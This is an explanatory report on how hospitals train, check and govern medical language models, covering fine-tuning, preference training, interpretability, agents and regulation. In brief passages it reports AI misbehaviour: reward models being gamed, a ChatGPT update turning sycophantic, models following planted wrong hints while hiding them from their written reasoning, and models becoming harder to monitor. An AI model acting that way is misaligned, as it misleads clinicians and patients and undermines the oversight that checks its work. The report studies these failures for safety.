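In supervised fine-tuning, a model is trained on example prompts paired with good answers. To teach a model to write discharge summaries, a hospital could pair the notes from each past admission with the summary the doctor wrote. The software adjusts the model's weights to make each word of the doctor's summary more probable. After thousands of examples, the model tends to write summaries like the hospital's own.

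Fine-tuning a model can work better than using a larger one. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* used records from a Swiss hospital to compare ways of generating discharge notes in German. A fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8×7B performed best, ahead of larger models given only instructions or a few examples.

But a fine-tuned model can still fail to ask the questions a clinician would. Seegmiller and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 144,000 real exchanges between patients and clinicians. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of the replies in the test sets, but the fine-tuned models did so in only 2% of their drafts, no more often than before the training.

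### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with comparisons, because it is often easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a perfect one. Suppose a model drafts two replies to a patient with a new rash. One asks when the rash appeared and whether it is spreading, and the other recommends a moisturiser. A clinician chooses the first, and clinicians then make the same kind of choice for thousands of other pairs.

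The trainer uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts which answer a clinician would prefer:

Chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a clinician chooses A is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or 73%. The chance is 50% with no gap and 95% with a gap of 3. Each time a clinician chooses A, training raises A's score relative to B's.

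In the last stage, the LLM writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Clinicians don't need to read these answers, so the LLM can practise on far more of them than people could rate. But the reward model is an imperfect copy of the clinicians' judgement, and the LLM may learn to write answers that score well without being good. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

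Training score = reward − β × ln(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability at the start)

The trainer chooses β, which sets the strength of the penalty. If the LLM has become eight times as likely to write a certain answer, the logarithm is about 2.1. The penalty would then cancel a gain in reward of about 1 with β at 0.5, but only about 0.2 with β at 0.1.

### A simpler alternative

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the LLM directly on the pairs, without a reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable than they were in the starting model. *Decoding large language models for radiology*, a review, describes DPO as cheaper, simpler and more stable than RLHF.

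Savage and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning alone and then with DPO added. These are their results for Llama 3 8B, a small open model:

| Task | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a urinary infection (F1 score) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Choosing who should answer a patient's message (F1 score) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Open-ended medical exam questions | 7% correct | 28% correct | 36% correct |
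| Summary quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |

Supervised fine-tuning was enough for the infection task, which had a clear rule, while DPO helped with the others. But most of the preference data did not come from clinicians comparing answers. For the exam questions, the rejected answer was a wrong option from the exam. For the summaries, the preferred version came from GPT-4 and the rejected one from a small Llama 2 model. GPT-4 also graded the results, so the scores may have risen partly because the summaries had become more like GPT-4's own.

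### Feedback that does not train the model

Clinicians' feedback changes a model only if someone later trains the model on it. A hospital may use thumbs-up ratings only to track quality. If doctors complain that summaries are too long, the hospital might add "use no more than 200 words" to the prompt, which doesn't alter the model's weights. *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders*, a review by Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025), treats prompts as a way to guide a model while it is in use and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a stage of its training.

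A hospital that sends feedback to a vendor may never find out whether it led to a software fix, a new prompt or more training. A developer's own programme can also be hard to classify. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and their feedback becomes criteria for measuring the models. Using such criteria only for measurement isn't RLHF, but a developer could also use them as a reward in training.

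Someone whose organisation does any of these things could easily tick "RLHF" in a survey. The same confusion may have affected the 32% figure for supervised fine-tuning in the 2024 survey.

### Why most hospitals don't train models

Most hospitals cannot change the weights of the models they use. Even Stanford, which built ChatEHR itself, connects to models from several providers through a gateway, as Stanford HAI describes in *How to build a safe secure medical AI platform*. A hospital can fine-tune a commercial model only if the provider offers that service.

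Hospitals with open models have the weights but may lack the computers. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, another Swiss study, describes a dilemma for hospitals, because leading commercial models process data outside the hospital and many hospitals lack the equipment to run models themselves. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan runs a very large open model inside its closed network, according to *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026). That project involved choosing the model, running it and building tools around it, none of which requires retraining.

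Training data are also scarce. Savage and colleagues used 1,300 messages to train their models to sort patients' messages, whereas Saint-Luc's month-long pilot produced only 47 ratings. Hospitals have plenty of old notes, but privacy rules restrict their use, and a model can reproduce passages from its training data. Savage and colleagues published most of their models but withheld those trained on patients' messages. Some vendors avoid patient data. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the AI developer Cohere is training a billing model for Ensemble entirely on synthetic data.

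The computing can be cheap for a small model. In the study by Savage and colleagues, 1,000 training steps for summarisation took about 50 minutes on one graphics processor, or 160 minutes with DPO. Experts' time costs more. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Ant Group paid 111 physicians to compare pairs of answers to 7,034 medical questions and to check the criteria for judging them. The work took 632 hours and cost $15,173 at $24 an hour, or about $2 per question. At $150 an hour, it would have cost about $95,000.

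The effort raised a small model's score on the hardest questions in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, from 5.2% to 22.9%. Most hospitals would find it easier to wait for a developer to do this work and then buy the resulting model.

### SafeMed-R1

*SafeMed-R1* describes one of the largest efforts to involve doctors in model training. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built the model on Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese LLM. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed exam-style questions with worked explanations, scored the explanations on five qualities and corrected some of them. The team started with 362,130 items and kept 311,088.

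The team kept only items that at least two clinicians had approved. If the reviewers shared the work equally, each gave about 3,900 approvals, or nearly 100 per working day, which would have left little time for difficult cases. Residents made up 90% of the reviewers, and about half of the residents were in their first or second year.

The team used the audited material for supervised fine-tuning, then applied reinforcement learning with its red-teaming questions. A reward model scored the answers against criteria from medical ethics, but the team does not describe training that model on clinicians' comparisons. The doctors therefore contributed mainly to the supervised fine-tuning, and it would be misleading to call SafeMed-R1 an example of reinforcement learning from clinicians' feedback.

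| Test | Qwen3-32B | After supervised fine-tuning | SafeMed-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams, average accuracy | 77.7% | 78.3% | 79.6% |
| MedSafety | 65.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| MedEthics | 64.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| MedSafetyBench, risk score (lower is safer) | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

Most of the improvement in safety and ethics came from supervised fine-tuning. MedSafety covers nine areas and MedEthics eleven, the same numbers as in the team's training material, so the model had probably been trained on similar questions. On MedSafetyBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, the team reports only about a 3% to 5% reduction in unsafe behaviour.

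Three experts also compared SafeMed-R1's answers with those of five junior doctors on 30 invented cases involving medication risks. They found no clear difference in correctness but rated the model higher for medication safety. Since they did not rate the original Qwen model, the comparison cannot show how much the training helped. The team does not report using the model in a hospital and did not measure effects on real patients.

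### A trained model in daily hospital use

The closest documented case in routine care comes from the computer company ASUS and an unnamed public hospital. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (*CLR-voyance*, 2026) first trained a model on the hospital network's notes, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The model learned the doctors' style and formatting but did poorly on the parts of a note that need clinical reasoning, such as the assessment and the plan.

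For the next version, the team used reinforcement learning on a public set of US hospital records. It hid the later part of each admission from the model and asked it what to do next. Another LLM, which was shown what the care team had done, wrote a marking scheme for each case, and the marks became the reward. The team left out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the model would learn from care that had gone well. But patients can recover despite a poor decision, so this reward may still teach the model to make some poor decisions.

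Four physicians checked this process. They reviewed the marking schemes for 230 cases and considered 89% of the criteria relevant. When they marked the model's answers themselves, they agreed moderately with the LLM's marks (kappa 0.42). They also found that the model sometimes described a 45-year-old man with a heart attack when the patient was a woman in her seventies.

The hospital has used the model for more than six months to draft parts of thousands of notes, which clinicians can edit before saving. Nagar and colleagues give no error rate for these notes in their account of the roll-out. They say the model has only eight billion weights because the hospital's own computers could not run a larger one quickly and reliably enough.

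### Learning from clinicians' edits

Doctors' edits could solve the shortage of training data, because doctors produce them every day at no extra cost. But many edits add information that the model never had, such as a potassium result that arrived after the consultation. If the trainer treats the edited note as the right answer, the model learns to make up plausible potassium results.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined this problem at Abridge, which sells an ambient scribe. They estimated from 30,000 real consultations that more than 45% of the notes clinicians had edited contained at least one addition the model's inputs did not support.

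They then tested how such edits affect training. Real edits are not public, so they had GPT-5.5 revise hospital summaries written by three small models to match what doctors had written for the same patients. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries cover more of what doctors would include, but made them less accurate. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Removing the unsupported edits before training prevented most of the loss in accuracy while keeping much of the gain in coverage.

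Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions and reached a similar result. In 80% of cases, the records supported the original model's summaries better than those of the model trained on all edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in 90% of cases. In one check, the filter matched clinicians' judgements about whether the record supported an edit only 78% of the time. A hospital whose vendor trains on edits should therefore ask how the vendor removes unsupported ones.

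### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

People often reward answers that they like. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward. The model became excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says the clicks were one of several changes that may have combined to cause the problem. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the model's agreeableness. A health chatbot trained this way might learn to agree with patients who want antibiotics for a cold.

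Using experts avoids some of this, but experts disagree. In Ant Group's project, three physicians compared each pair of answers and were unanimous in only 55% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The team trained the model on the majority view, which one of the three physicians disagreed with in the other 45% of cases.

Some of these disagreements reflect real differences between specialties. In blind comparisons, two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the ASUS model to GPT-5 in 86% of cases, while two family doctors did so in 48%. The ASUS model's answers were almost three times as long as GPT-5's. The surgeons valued completeness because an omission could amount to negligence, but the family doctors wanted responses that gave the answer first and suggested fewer unnecessary tests. A hospital that trained one model on both groups' preferences might satisfy neither group.

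Even within one field, the benefits of shared training may have a limit. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that their best trained model would reduce clinicians' editing by about 25%, and that using another clinician's reply as the draft would reduce it by 24%.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities it was not meant to change. When Nagar and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on their hospital cases, the model began to copy the short reference answers and its score fell from 75% to 52%. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 78%, and blending the trained weights with the original ones raised it to 85%.

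Safety training is vulnerable for the same reason, because fine-tuning changes the weights that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The evidence from medical models is mixed. In the SafeMed-R1 team's tests, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-70B had the worst risk score, at 1.58, while another, Baichuan-M2-32B, had one of the best, at 1.15. The team did not test the model that HuatuoGPT's developers started from, so HuatuoGPT's medical training may not be the cause of its poor score. A hospital that fine-tunes a model should still repeat its red-team tests afterwards, since the developer's safety results apply only to the original weights.

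## What can interpretability tools tell a hospital?

Testing can show how often a model makes mistakes, but a doctor reading one summary also wants to know whether that summary is right. Interpretability tools are supposed to help with this. Surveys use the term "interpretability" for at least four things, which require different skills and are used to answer different questions.

Suppose a 72-year-old woman goes home after treatment for heart failure. An LLM writes her discharge summary, which includes the sentence "Furosemide increased to 80 mg a day; repeat kidney blood test within one week." Furosemide removes excess fluid from the body and can affect the kidneys.

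| Tool | What it could show about this sentence | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Source link | The ward note that records the new dose | Any clinician, if the vendor provides links |
| Input attribution | How much each document in the prompt influenced the advice about the blood test | Technical staff who can rerun the model with altered inputs |
| Written reasoning | The reasons the model gives for the one-week deadline | Any clinician, if the vendor displays them |
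| Internal analysis | Whether the model's internal representation of the patient's race or sex affects the advice | Researchers who have the model's weights |

### Links from a summary to its sources

Software can add links after the model has written the summary. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe a system in which a clinician clicks on a sentence and the original note opens at the closest match. The software turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares two lists, A and B:

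Similarity = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The software links the summary sentence to the highest-scoring sentence in the note and classes the summary sentence as verified if the score is at least 0.70. Clinicians helped choose that threshold, but nobody formally validated it.

Two sentences can be similar without one supporting the other. "Furosemide increased to 80 mg" and "furosemide not increased to 80 mg" could easily score above 0.70, and the software would then class a dangerous mistake as verified. The software also shows only one source sentence, so the link in the example might lead to the new dose but not to any request for a blood test.

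The 46 clinicians and medical students who tried the system on two invented patient charts gave it an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. The research team included the vendor, Abstractive Health. The study did not measure whether the links helped anyone find an error.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately physicians answered questions with and without an LLM summary that included references to its sources. It did not measure the effect of the references themselves. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure, sometimes with the summary and sometimes with only the record. They took 9.5 minutes per patient and answered 86.7% of questions correctly with the summary, compared with 10.3 minutes and 88.1% without it. Chance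 could explain both differences. The physicians valued the references, but when they had a summary they relied on it alone for about 70% of the questions.

There still seems to be no direct evidence that links help clinicians find errors. A hospital could test this by planting errors in summaries and giving only half of the reviewers the links.

### How often a cited source supports the text

A model can also supply its own sources as it writes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 invented questions about four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to back up each claim with an exact quote. Software checked that the quote appeared in the guideline, and an LLM judged whether it supported every part of the claim. These are the results for six of the models:

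| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Claims fully supported by the quote | Fully supported after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 5's quotes supported only part of the claim, like a link that confirms the furosemide dose but not the blood test. The last column shows that the guidelines usually contained the missing support, so the main fault was a poor choice of quote. But a busy doctor would still have to open the guideline to tell a true claim with a weak quote from a false one. The results could also differ for patient records, which are longer and less tidy than guidelines.

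Models that cite published research have a more basic problem, because their references may be inaccurate or may not exist. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, reviewers could confirm the existence of only 60 of 162 references from a GPT-4 chat tool. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, about 49% of citations on orthopaedic questions had fully correct details, and the study did not check whether those sources supported the advice. A link into a patient's record at least leads to a real note, but a doctor may take the link as proof and never click on it.

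### Scores for the influence of each input

Input attribution estimates how much each part of the prompt contributed to an output. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, work without access to the model's weights. LIME makes many altered versions of the input and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. SHAP uses Shapley values, which were originally developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members.

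In the discharge summary, suppose the model has a 10% chance of advising a blood test within a week if the prompt contains neither the patient's latest kidney result nor her new furosemide dose. The chance is 40% with only the kidney result, 30% with only the dose, and 80% with both. The Shapley value of each item is its average effect over the two orders in which someone could add them:

Kidney result: (30 + 50) ÷ 2 = 40 points

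New dose: (20 + 40) ÷ 2 = 30 points

Together they account for the full rise from 10% to 80%. Twenty documents have more than a million possible combinations, so the software tests only a sample. Someone also has to choose which sentence to explain, because different parts of a summary may depend on different documents.

These scores could expose a fault, such as advice that depends mostly on a kidney result from five years ago. They can't show whether the advice is right, or what the model has learned about kidney results. To get the scores, a hospital would also need to change the prompt and rerun the model many times, which few finished products allow.

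### Does written reasoning reflect how the model reached its answer?

Many models can write out their reasoning step by step, which researchers call a chain of thought. For the blood test, a model might write that furosemide can affect the kidneys and that the patient's last result was slightly high. Both statements could be true even if the model had copied the deadline from an old summary.

Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. This is different from accuracy, and reading the reasoning isn't enough to establish faithfulness. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes too.

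Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The models answered each question and quoted the part of it that they said each step of their reasoning relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quoted part at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

If removing a reasoning step doesn't change the answer, that doesn't prove the step was irrelevant. When a fever, a cough and a chest X-ray all point to pneumonia, removing any one of them should leave the diagnosis unchanged. The team also found that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and took this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and average accuracy fell by one to five percentage points.

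Afolabi and colleagues found clearer evidence in a second test, in which they added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. In a hospital, a wrong diagnosis in an old note could have the same effect. The model might repeat it and justify it with the patient's symptoms.

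In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in exam questions, such as "acute" to "chronic" or a patient's age. In 11 small open models, 72.9% of these changes altered neither the answer nor the reasoning, though the rate ranged from 26% to 96% between models. One model still reasoned about acute mountain sickness when the question was about the chronic form. However, two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of the 197 altered questions they reviewed, so a model could reasonably have ignored some of the changes.

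High accuracy does not guarantee faithful reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct clinical answers often had less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

A doctor can still use a model's written reasoning as a list of claims to check. If the model writes that the patient's last kidney result was high, the doctor can look up the result.

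### Race and sex inside the model

Each layer of an LLM turns every word it processes into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers who have the model's weights can read these numbers, change them and see what happens to the output.

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used this method on OLMo-7B, a small open model. When they asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real US patients. When they copied activations from the word "Male" in another prompt into one of the model's middle layers and amplified them, every invented patient was a man. Race was harder to change because the model represented it in several layers.

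The team then removed references to sex from 1,000 real hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, and used the activations to make the model treat each patient as female or male. The model classified patients as at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when it treated them as female. In a similar test of race, the gap between Black and white patients was 8.25 points. The gaps varied with the wording of the question. In a separate test with one case for each comparison, the correct diagnosis moved by an average of only 0.24 places in the model's list between male and female patients, and 0.08 between Black and white patients.

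A hospital could run a simpler version of this test without access to the model's weights. When Ahsan and colleagues only stated the patient's sex or race in the prompt, the gap in depression risk was 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 points for race. For the discharge summary, staff could change only the patient's stated race and see whether the advice about the blood test changed. Only 18 of the 78 studies that Ferreira and Rosa reviewed reported any analysis of bias.

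The simple test can miss bias when a model infers race from other details. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that breaks Gemma's activations into thousands of features. Only 4.3% of the hospital notes in their data mentioned race, but one feature in the larger model had a higher value for a random Black patient than for a random white patient about 72% of the time. That feature responded to the words "African American" and also to mentions of cocaine and prison.

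When the researchers amplified this feature, the share of patients the model classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. The same change to a feature for white patients had little effect. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason. Because the amplification was artificial, these figures show that the association exists but don't measure how much it affects ordinary answers.

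They also tried to reduce the bias by switching the feature off. This worked better than an instruction to avoid stereotypes when the models invented patients:

| Condition of the invented patient | Black patients, original model | With an instruction | With the feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

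In more realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient from hospital notes, switching off all race-related features changed the model's preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3%. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of the five tasks, but overcorrected in the task about cocaine. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) also found that information about race and ethnicity is spread across a model's internals, which may be why switching off a few features has so little effect.

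There is no clear example of a hospital analysing a model's internals to check a tool in daily use. Both of these studies came from Northeastern University and used research datasets. In early 2025, Ahsan and colleagues believed theirs was the first use of such methods on LLMs for healthcare, so the 25% of respondents who reported interpretability tools a year earlier almost certainly meant something else. A hospital that runs an open model could try this kind of analysis, but it would need specialist staff, and the results would apply only to that model.

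### Model cards and US rules

A model card is a document that describes a model's intended use, training data, test results and known limits. It might state that the vendor tested the model's discharge summaries only on adult patients with notes in English. A children's hospital would then know to do its own tests, but the card wouldn't explain why the model recommended a blood test within a week in one patient's summary.

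A US federal rule from 2024 requires suppliers of certified health software, which includes most hospital EHRs, to give users this kind of information about certain AI tools. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping this model-card requirement in a draft rule called HTI-5. *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026), a February letter from the American Hospital Association, still listed AI transparency among the existing requirements for certified software. A hospital should check whether the proposal has since become final. It can also ask for the same information in its contract, which would also cover tools outside the certified software.

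### Do clinicians need explanations, or is good testing enough?

People who favour testing point out that doctors already prescribe drugs such as lithium without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. On this view, a hospital should ask how often a summary tool makes serious errors and for which patients, and a persuasive explanation is a distraction from those questions. Afolabi and colleagues cite a 2021 critique by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who called current approaches to explainable AI in healthcare a "false hope". The concern is that people trust a model too much when explanations make it appear to reason like a person, though it may be relying on crude shortcuts.

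Afolabi and colleagues' own survey gives some support to this concern. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the three models' answers to 30 patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, but the laypeople rated all three models about equally well.

Supporters of explanations reply that a model's good average results may depend on a shortcut that fails in unusual cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* compares this to a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student would pass many exams but miss the patient whose heart tracing pointed to a different cause. Testing can find this fault only if the test set includes such patients.

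People also need reasons when they want to challenge a decision. The American Hospital Association wants insurers to make their algorithms transparent so that clinicians can understand why an insurer refused to pay for treatment. It cites a survey across 16 states in which only 23% of health plans told providers how and when they used AI. An insurer's explanation would have to give the actual reason for the refusal to be of much use, since a doctor given a made-up reason would contest the wrong thing.

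The value of an explanation depends on whether the doctor can check the output in another way. She can check the furosemide dose in the discharge summary against the ward note without knowing anything about the model. If the summary also calls for a blood test within a week and no colleague asked for one, she has no note to check the deadline against and must decide whether it suits this patient. Reading the model's reasons might remind her to look at the last kidney result, but she can learn how often the tool's follow-up advice is wrong only from past tests of the tool.

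## How are these steps expected to change?

Most hospital safety steps are designed for cases where a model writes something and a person decides what to do with it. This will happen less often if hospitals adopt agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps or actions themselves, such as placing an order or sending a message.

Laws already in force are the strongest evidence of what hospitals will have to do. Hospitals' own plans are weaker evidence because budgets and priorities change. Predictions are weaker still, and many come from people who sell AI or AI safety products.

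### Plans for agents

Censinet reports that 63% of the 51 healthcare organisations in the CHIME Foundation's late 2025 survey planned to implement agents within 12 months. Most of the AI they used at the time only made recommendations. About four of the organisations (8%) felt very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. In the 2026 benchmarking study, Censinet found that 64% of organisations were experimenting with agents or already using them, while 8% ruled them out.

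The second figure does not show that the first group carried out its plans, because an organisation would count towards the 64% even if only one analyst had tried an agent on invented data. The 63% comes from only 51 organisations, so the share among similar organisations could be anywhere from about 49% to 75%. Censinet also does not report what the agents would do, which matters because an agent that chases unpaid bills is much less dangerous than one that orders drugs.

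Hospitals' 2024 plans to use an LLM inside their EHR predicted well what they did by 2025. But those plans were for a specific product that many could get from their EHR supplier. "Agentic AI" is a much vaguer term, so plans to use it may be a less reliable predictor.

Large-scale use may also take longer than these surveys suggest. Garewal cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in some areas and only 2% across the whole organisation. Executives expected generative and agentic AI to make up 19% of technology budgets in the year ahead.

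In October 2026, technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere still had AI tools they would not deploy, according to *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026). Respondents to the November 2025 opinion survey in Becker's Hospital Review also seemed cautious. Only 12.5% said that fully autonomous AI had given their organisation the most value, and 75% relied on people to validate AI output. However, all the published percentages are multiples of 12.5, so the sample may have been only eight people.

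### Why a person cannot approve every step

If a patient asks for more blood pressure tablets, an agent might read her message, find the old prescription, look up her last kidney test, check for drug interactions, order a new test, write the prescription, send it to the pharmacy and reply to her. In a clinic with 100 such requests a day, a clinician who approved all eight actions would make 800 decisions. At 20 seconds each, this would take almost four and a half hours.

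If the clinician approved only the finished prescription, they would not see the earlier steps. The prescription might look normal even if the agent had used a kidney result from the wrong year. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all eight steps will be right 92% of the time. For a task with 30 steps, the figure falls to 74%.

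A clinician can check a draft note before signing it, but an agent that works overnight may send a message or place an order before anyone looks. Hospitals will therefore probably require approval only for the riskiest actions, limit what else the agent can do, and check a sample of its work afterwards. They would then depend more on guardrails and monitoring, which surveys so far have found to be less common than human involvement.

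Someone also has to act on what the monitoring finds. In Censinet's benchmarking study, 38% of organisations either shared responsibility for AI risk between groups without a clear way to escalate problems, or had not clearly decided who was responsible.

### What the new standards and laws ask for

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* explains that it is voluntary and does not certify individual products. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026), its standards cover five areas:

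- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring, evaluating and validating safety, performance and responsible use
- transparency, education and training

None of these headings mentions red teaming, software guardrails or human review. A heading that used the word "guardrails" would not necessarily refer to software, because Joint Commission (2025) guidance used the word for an organisation's processes for deploying, validating and testing AI.

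Healthcare Dive reports that Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first organisation to earn the certification. The health system announced this in July 2026, and there seems to be no public count of how many others have followed. In Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), the health system says its tracing of every AI tool is like a hospital survey, the inspection that accreditors carry out. Hackensack Meridian had been refining its AI systems for years, so its success is weak evidence of how an average hospital would do.

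The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, released governance playbooks at about the same time. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* covers both. Hospitals can choose whether to follow the playbooks, and Garewal notes that the certification standards align with them.

These standards would have much more force if accreditation required them, because many US hospitals use accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments. As of April 2026, the Joint Commission had not added its AI guidance to its accreditation requirements, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026).

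Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed are exempt. This gives organisations a reason to review messages, but if a doctor approves a draft after only a quick glance, the patient could receive a poorly checked message with no label. The law also allows a chatbot to answer without review, as long as the patient sees the label.

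The European Union's AI Act places broader duties on organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the supplier. High-risk systems include AI that triages emergency patients and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk.

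As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to uses such as emergency triage from August 2026, and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Hospitals should check which dates are now in force.

| Standard or law | Who has to follow it | Red teaming | Software guardrails | Human review |
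|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission certification | Hospitals that choose to apply | Not in the five headings | Not in the five headings | Not in the five headings |
| California's Assembly Bill 3030 | Health facilities and practices in California | No | No | Exempts a message from the label |
| EU AI Act, deployers' duties | Deployers of high-risk AI | No | No | Required, as human oversight |

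The EU Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. Neither law sets a maximum error rate for a hospital's tool or a minimum time for reviewing its output.

US federal policy is moving towards fewer requirements. HIT Consultant reports that the government has finalised HTI-5, the rule whose draft proposed dropping model cards.

### What hospitals want from the rules

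The American Hospital Association opposes standalone AI regulation, which it says could duplicate existing rules on privacy, medical devices and discrimination. It supports monitoring AI-enabled medical devices after release, with more checks for riskier tools, and suggests that the US Food and Drug Administration could require manufacturers to do this monitoring. It also wants AI vendors that hold patient data to meet the same privacy and security standards as hospitals.

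The association is stricter about insurers. It wants a trained clinician to independently review every recommendation to deny care, whether or not AI produced it. By its figures, insurers eventually pay 70% of the claims they first deny.

Hospitals have a financial interest here, since insurers' denials cost them money and monitoring would add to their costs. But safety is also a reason to treat denials differently, because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a clinician can correct a draft note before anyone uses it. By the same logic, a hospital's own agent would need closer review if it could cancel a test or refuse an appointment.

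### Utah's plan for reducing human review

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which AI can issue a patient's first prescription for acne treatment. The company, Nolla Health, says this is the first such pilot that a US state regulator has authorised. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), adults in Utah download an app, prove their identity, give consent, answer questions about their health and scan their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

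The pilot covers only mild to moderate acne. The app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says clinicians also handle any treatment that isn't applied to the skin (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

Nolla plans to reduce physicians' involvement in three stages:

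| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case after the AI has prescribed, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
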